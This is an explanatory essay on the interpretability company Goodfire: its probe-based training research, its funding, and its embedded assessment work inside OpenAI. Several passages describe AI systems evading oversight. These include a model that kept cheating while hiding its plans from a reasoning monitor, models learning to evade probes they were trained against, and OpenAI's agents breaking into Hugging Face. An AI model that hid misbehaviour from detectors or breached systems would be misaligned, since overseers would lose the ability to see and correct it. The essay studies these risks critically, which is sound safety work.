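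To separate the lessons, Goodfire starts with the gradient, which shows how the model would have to change to fit the example better. It takes the dot product of each SAE feature's direction and the gradient at the activations, weights the result by how active the feature is, and averages over the text. This gives a labelled list of what the example would strengthen. For the pirate text, the list included maths and pirate speech, along with transitional phrases beginning with "So" and an encouraging tone, which nobody meant to teach. An engineer could write that the model should stop talking like a pirate, and a language model could match this instruction to the labels and reject the corresponding changes. McGrath imagines a language model doing this for every training example, guided by a written constitution.

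The hard part is rejecting the pirate speech. McGrath says the obvious method, deleting the pirate part of the gradient, fails. If maths lies along (1, 0) and pirate speech along (0, 1), this method changes an update of (2, 1) to (2, 0). But training on the texts still rewards pirate speech, so the model learns it somewhere else, such as in a later layer. Goodfire's rule is therefore not to fight gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. A method should remove the reason for learning something, because if it only blocks one way of learning it, the model will learn it another way.

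*Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview with McGrath and Balsam, gives inoculation prompting, a technique from other researchers, as an example. Engineers who expect a model to cheat during training tell it beforehand that cheating is fine. When it then cheats, it is following its instructions, so the reward doesn't teach it to ignore them. The drawback is that every training example gets the same prompt, even if it offers no chance to cheat, whereas Goodfire wants to respond to each example separately.

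Outsiders can't check the central claim because the method is mostly unpublished. In his essay, McGrath says that suitable algorithms exist but doesn't describe the one for the pirate text, and in the interview he gives both commercial and safety reasons for withholding details.

One of Goodfire's later results also raises doubt about how much the approach adds. The company has a method for predicting what a model will learn from a dataset, based on which features are active as the model reads it. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that once researchers had found something they didn't want the model to learn, filtering out the offending data and penalising the feature during training had about the same effect and did about the same collateral damage. An engineer with plenty of data could therefore just filter it. The case for intervening is stronger in reinforcement learning, where the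 model produces its own examples by trial and error, so nobody can read them in advance.

### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire's first published test of intentional design deals with hallucinations, which are false claims that a model makes up. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Checking such answers is slow and expensive, so the team paid for the checking once and trained probes to imitate it:

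1. Gemma answered the questions, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims and checked them by web search.
2. From these labels the team trained one probe to locate claims in Gemma's activations and another to estimate whether each claim was false.
3. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to decide whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and write a response.
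4. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, while reinforcement learning trained the working copy to earn higher scores. Responses also had to be legible and on topic.

Training ran for 360 steps. Computing the rewards for the first 300 cost about $3,800, and the team estimates that using Gemini for the same job would have cost $344,000.

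The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but training alone accounts for little of it. Suppose the original Gemma makes 100 false claims. The trained model on its own makes 90. To get down to 42, the system has to keep the monitoring probes running, insert Gemma's corrections and retractions into the answer as it writes, and choose the best of 32 attempts at each one. Fixing individual claims removes 13 of the 58. Another 35 disappear because the insertions improve the rest of the answer, as Gemma no longer builds on an early mistake and seems to become more careful. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the paper, says that this same effect removes about 25 false claims when Gemma is untrained.

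The monitor catches only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and about 15% of its flags are false alarms. Gemma corrects 22% of the hallucinations the monitor catches, properly retracts 36% and mishandles the rest, so about 32% of all the hallucinations are properly fixed.

Prasad and colleagues found no sign that the trained Gemma reduced its errors by saying less. It made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. When Gemini compared unlabelled pairs of answers from the two models, it preferred the trained model's 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, except on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. However, the team's benchmark set-up gave the original Gemma 23.3 on the MATH test, where Google had reported 83.8, and a set-up that misses most of a model's ability could also miss damage to it.

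The most important check for safety was whether the probes still worked on the trained model. After training, the team ran the reward probes on activations from both the trained model and the frozen copy, and used each set of scores to pick the best of 32 responses. The two methods fixed hallucinations at essentially the same rate, so training had apparently not changed the representations that the probes rely on, or not enough to matter. The comparison used a single random seed, and Goodfire calls it "only a first data point".

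### Can a model learn to hide from the detector?

That check responds to the main objection to all such work, which is that training on a detector's output rewards bad behaviour the detector misses as well as good behaviour. After training, the detector flags neither, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence of good behaviour. This loss could be serious, because Amodei and others hope to use interpretability as a test set, which means keeping it out of training.

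Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, raised a precedent with McGrath and Balsam. OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model cheated less at first, then started cheating again without writing down its plans. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this kind of training "the most forbidden technique".

McGrath agrees that the crude version fails. If engineers send the training signal back through the probe, the gradient gives the exact changes to the activations that would evade the probe, and the behaviour hardly needs to change. The hallucination experiment avoids this because the probe runs on a frozen copy of the model, and the model being trained receives only a score for its text. Training could then defeat the probe only by producing wording that makes a false correction look true in the frozen copy's activations. McGrath thinks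 that learning to make good corrections was easier. Gemini's web-search checks, which didn't rely on the probes, support this because they also found fewer false claims.

This is a good answer for hallucinations, but it doesn't apply to the cases people fear most. Researchers can check a claim about history against outside sources, but they have no such check for deception, so they couldn't tell a model that had stopped deceiving from one that had learned to evade the probe. Balsam makes the same distinction and advises against using these methods to make a model less deceptive. McGrath wouldn't yet use them in training a frontier model at all. He would first want serious tests showing that auditors could find a model's faults at least as well as before.

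Other evidence is mixed. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, published a broader study of such set-ups a few days after Goodfire's paper. As McGrath and Balsam describe it, some set-ups did teach models to hide, and the outcome depended largely on whether the probe was accurate and whether the model was trained through it. Goodfire stopped its own experiment because too much training made Gemma incoherent. The probe had not failed by then, but a model that could withstand more training might give a different result. Balsam has since told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire has made related methods work on models of up to a trillion parameters, and that models sometimes evade the probe in its tests.

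McGrath also proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as SAEs. A company tests a model thoroughly only once before release, so it can use slower methods then, including AI agents that investigate the model at length. But he concedes that tools built on the same assumptions may fail together. Most of the successful tools so far assume superposition, which his colleague Cammarata now disputes.

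The research is arguably worth doing even if Goodfire's results don't generalise. All training rewards some stand-in for what people want, and a model can also learn to game rewards based on its visible outputs. Some things people care about, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test, may be much easier to specify from its internals. The details of the training probably matter a great deal too. If engineers keep retraining a detector to keep up with the model, they may push the model towards representations that no probe can read. If they train against a frozen detector, they can at least try to fit a new one afterwards. Only experiments can show which of these worries are real, and experiments on small models don't put anyone's safety checks at risk.

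The approach is weakest if the experiments seem to succeed, because a laboratory that finds a way to reduce detected cheating has a strong reason to use it and much less reason to look for cheating that the detector misses. Goodfire could face a similar temptation if its investors expect income from frontier training.

Balsam replies that there may be no choice. He says monitoring might be enough as long as a model's weights stay fixed after release. But if future models keep learning while they work, the only hope will be to control the training, and he doesn't think anyone has worked out how to do that yet.

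## Selling interpretability and staying independent

In the 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, Sonya Huang asked Ho why interpretability needed its own company when the labs that build the models should care about it and already have teams working on it. Ho answered that those teams mostly study their own employer's models, while an outside company can choose its own direction and see more of the field. He called a third party's view "deeply necessary" and said many of Goodfire's researchers had joined because they agreed.

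He also argued for independence on the grounds that Goodfire works on language, image, video and genomics models with different designs, and he expects lessons from one kind to help with the others. There is some evidence that they do. Cammarata's case against superposition began with an image model and moved on to language models, and Goodfire has steered both language and protein models along curves. But a company doesn't have to be independent to work on many kinds of models, since Google DeepMind also builds language, image and biology models.

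A better reason is that a court trying to learn why a model did something would have good grounds to prefer an expert who doesn't work for the model's maker. Botha touched on this when he asked how soon a court would call Ho to testify about a model's behavior. Ho guessed a few years. He expected some big failures by then, and thought the expert might be him or someone from a large laboratory.

Independence limits Goodfire's access to the most capable closed models, because it needs permission to study them from the companies it is meant to be independent of. It can study open models freely, but the market Huang suggested there, removing foreign propaganda from the models, didn't sound lucrative. Ho said interpretability could help, but that it was already relatively easy to train the propaganda out of a DeepSeek model.

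### The money

Goodfire announced three funding rounds in eighteen months, worth $207 million in total.

| Round | Announced | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 15 August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
| Series A | 17 April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures |
| Series B | 5 February 2026 | $150 million, at a $1.25 billion valuation | B Capital |

Ho's pitch grew more ambitious as Goodfire raised more money. In Deng's seed announcement, he said the founders shared a mission to advance humanity's understanding of advanced AI. Nnamdi Iregbulem of Lightspeed, an investor, sounded more commercial, saying he expected Goodfire's tools to become a basic part of how developers build with AI. When Ho announced the Series A, he argued that nobody knows how to fix AI models because nobody understands how they fail. By the Series B, he was writing on Goodfire's blog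 that interpretability would let people "design intelligence rather than stumbling into it".

Anthropic joined Goodfire's Series A. Ho told Sequoia that he thought it was Anthropic's first investment in another company, and attributed it to a shared sense of urgency about interpretability. He didn't say how much Anthropic invested. Lightspeed and Menlo Ventures, larger backers that led Goodfire's first two rounds, are also major investors in Anthropic. These ties don't give Anthropic control of Goodfire, but readers would need to know about them if Goodfire ever published a comparison of Claude with a rival's model.

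### What a public benefit corporation must do

Goodfire describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies pursuing a social purpose as well as profit. In Delaware, where most American startups incorporate, the requirements are modest. The company must name a specific public benefit in its charter, and its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others affected by the company's conduct. At least every two years, they must report to shareholders on how well the company has promoted the benefit.

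Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give the public benefit, and it doesn't require an outside audit or a public report. Only shareholders can sue if they think the company has abandoned its purpose, and in a private company they must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a startup, those shareholders are mostly the founders and investors. The directors can still accept any lawful contract or sell the company.

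Goodfire's status as a public benefit corporation is more useful for protecting its directors. If they turn down money for the sake of the company's purpose, a shareholder will find it harder to argue that they broke their duty. That could matter when they are deciding whether to accept a large offer. But Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations too, so the status does not set Goodfire apart from the companies it might inspect.

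### Customers and the Alzheimer's result

In its Series B announcement, Goodfire names the Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models of biology, as partners, but doesn't say which of them pay. Neither that announcement nor Deng's gives any revenue, so outsiders can't tell how much of the business is sales and how much is investor-funded research. Goodfire did announce a SOC 2 Type II certification in May 2026, which is a modest sign of ordinary selling because large customers often require this outside audit of a company's data security.

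Goodfire also says it works "deeply and selectively" with a few teams on a shared platform. For now, the business looks more like a research consultancy with good software than the developer tool Lightspeed described in 2024.

Before Goodfire existed, McGrath tested the idea behind its life-sciences work, that experts can learn something new from a model. He co-authored a paper in which the team extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and taught them to grandmasters.

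With Prima Mente, Goodfire tried the same thing in medicine. It studied a model trained on epigenetic data, which records chemical marks on DNA, to find out how the model recognised Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire reports finding a new class of biomarkers, based on the lengths of DNA fragments in the blood. It calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data.

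The announcement gives no accuracy figure or number of patients, so it can't show how useful the biomarkers would be to a doctor. Fragment lengths depend partly on how a clinic collects and stores its blood samples. A model could pick up differences between clinics instead of the disease, so the biomarkers need to work on samples from clinics whose data wasn't used to find them.

Even so, Ho could only hope for this kind of discovery when he talked about Evo 2 in 2025. It also has an advantage over most safety work, because once Goodfire has named a biomarker, biologists can measure it in new patients without trusting Goodfire's tools or examining the model's internals. If hospitals and drug companies will pay for such findings, Goodfire has a source of income that doesn't depend on AI laboratories.

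### What would justify $1.25 billion?

On LessWrong in February 2026, a critic argued that Goodfire's valuation made sense only if its tools would help train frontier models. If so, the company's finances would push it towards the use that worries safety researchers most, training against detectors. McGrath, rather than Ho, replied that people were not using the tools this way.

The two were partly addressing different questions. McGrath described what was happening at the time, whereas a valuation depends on what investors expect to happen later. Suppose investors think Goodfire has a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth $12.5 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. If they ignore how long that would take, $1.25 billion is a fair price, even if no frontier laboratory has yet used the tools in training. But they have to believe there is a market big enough for a $12.5 billion company.

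The critic's "only" is too strong, because medicine could be such a market, and so could monitoring models after release. Still, Goodfire's announcement supports much of the argument. In it, Goodfire says it is starting to put more energy into training, invites teams that build frontier systems to become partners, and predicts a "paradigm shift" in how people train and deploy models. This is hard to reconcile with McGrath's caution about using such methods on frontier models, because the company may one day have to disappoint its investors if he holds to it.

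### OpenAI's offer

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. While OpenAI's staff tried to work out how its AI had caused this and other security breaches, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire and discussed an acquisition or a partnership, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information also reported that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

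In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a report that Goodfire turned down the acquisition. The stated reason was that Goodfire thought it could be "more valuable otherwise", which could mean more useful to the world as an independent company or worth more than $5 billion later. Mowshowitz leaves readers to draw their own conclusions about motive.

Either way, the refusal is the best evidence of Goodfire's independence, because it meant turning down a lot of money. The offer was at least four times the February valuation. If that valuation included the new money, the Series B investors had bought 12% of the company for $150 million, and a sale at $5 billion would have made their stake worth about $600 million within a year. Under OpenAI's ownership, Goodfire would have had far better access to OpenAI's frontier models. But it would probably have lost access to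 rivals' models, and most of the other advantages Ho gave as reasons for staying separate.

The episode also supports the LessWrong critic's case, since the highest publicly known price considered for Goodfire came from a frontier laboratory. But it doesn't show that OpenAI wanted the tools for training. OpenAI was trying to explain its agents' behaviour at the time of the talks, and might have been willing to pay a great deal for a company that was good at investigating it.

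### Inside OpenAI's training runs

Goodfire got access to OpenAI without selling the company. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that researchers from four outside organisations would work inside OpenAI on its models. The four were Goodfire; Apollo Research; METR, which measures what AI systems can do and how risky they are; and Transluce, which builds tools for understanding AI behaviour. Their tasks differ considerably, as shown by the announcement and the assessors' own posts, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

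| Assessor | What it examines | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site; findings for OpenAI and the public |
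| Goodfire | Monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire also publishes some |

Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to analyse the insides of OpenAI's models. OpenAI says it gives assessors what each assessment needs, which can include model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. OpenAI's researchers will then use Goodfire's findings to improve safety.

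Mowshowitz thinks this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. The description is fair, because Goodfire's role is much closer to that of a consultant, who tells a client what is wrong so that the client can fix it, than to that of an auditor, who tells everyone else whether to trust the client. That isn't improper, and it may well make the models safer sooner than a public report would.

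A firm has a conflict of interest when it is paid both to help a client and to evaluate it. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work there. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Goodfire could face the same conflict if it helps repair an OpenAI model and later tells the public that the model is safe.

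The repair work also brings back a milder form of the objection to training on detectors. Suppose Goodfire's tools flag a fault, and each adjustment OpenAI's engineers make to the training has a 50% chance of removing it, a 40% chance of leaving it visible and a 10% chance of hiding it from the tools. If the engineers keep making adjustments until the flag disappears, the chance that the fault is still there is 10 out of 60, or about 17%, although each attempt had only a 10% chance of hiding it. People make the adjustments, and the detector's output never enters the training procedure, but the engineers are still selecting for models that pass. McGrath's advice to test with different tools from those used in training would apply here too.

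### Terms and objections

OpenAI's protocols for the scheme cover conflict-of-interest disclosures, cool-off periods and responsible disclosure before publication. A cool-off period usually makes a person wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assessed. That would deal with a researcher who hopes for a job at OpenAI, but it does less about company-wide conflicts. Goodfire has two large ones. OpenAI recently explored buying Goodfire, which could lead it to favor OpenAI, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, which could have the opposite effect.

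Apollo has described its publication terms in the most detail. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI has described Goodfire's role more loosely, saying that Goodfire will publish findings as the collaboration progresses.

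Much of the criticism was that Altman had broken a promise. In September, after details of the Hugging Face attack came out, he had said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the access was very narrow, and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She considers these interviews important because employees can tell assessors what they have missed. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

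Mowshowitz also thinks the scheme falls well short of Altman's pledge, but he calls the four assessors good choices and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. He hopes the pilot will lead to the fuller access Altman promised.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, replied in NPR's report that assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

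These objections are weaker for Goodfire than for the others. A team that debugs training runs needs the checkpoints and training data more than it needs Slack, and it could hardly help OpenAI's researchers without talking to them. Goodfire's independence is also harder to judge, because most of its findings will go to people who have no duty to pass them on.

Apollo has already used its freedom to complain. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to tell whether models might act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. Ho published his case for an independent laboratory more than a year before the OpenAI work, and he didn't say in it what Goodfire would do if a client limited its access in the same way.
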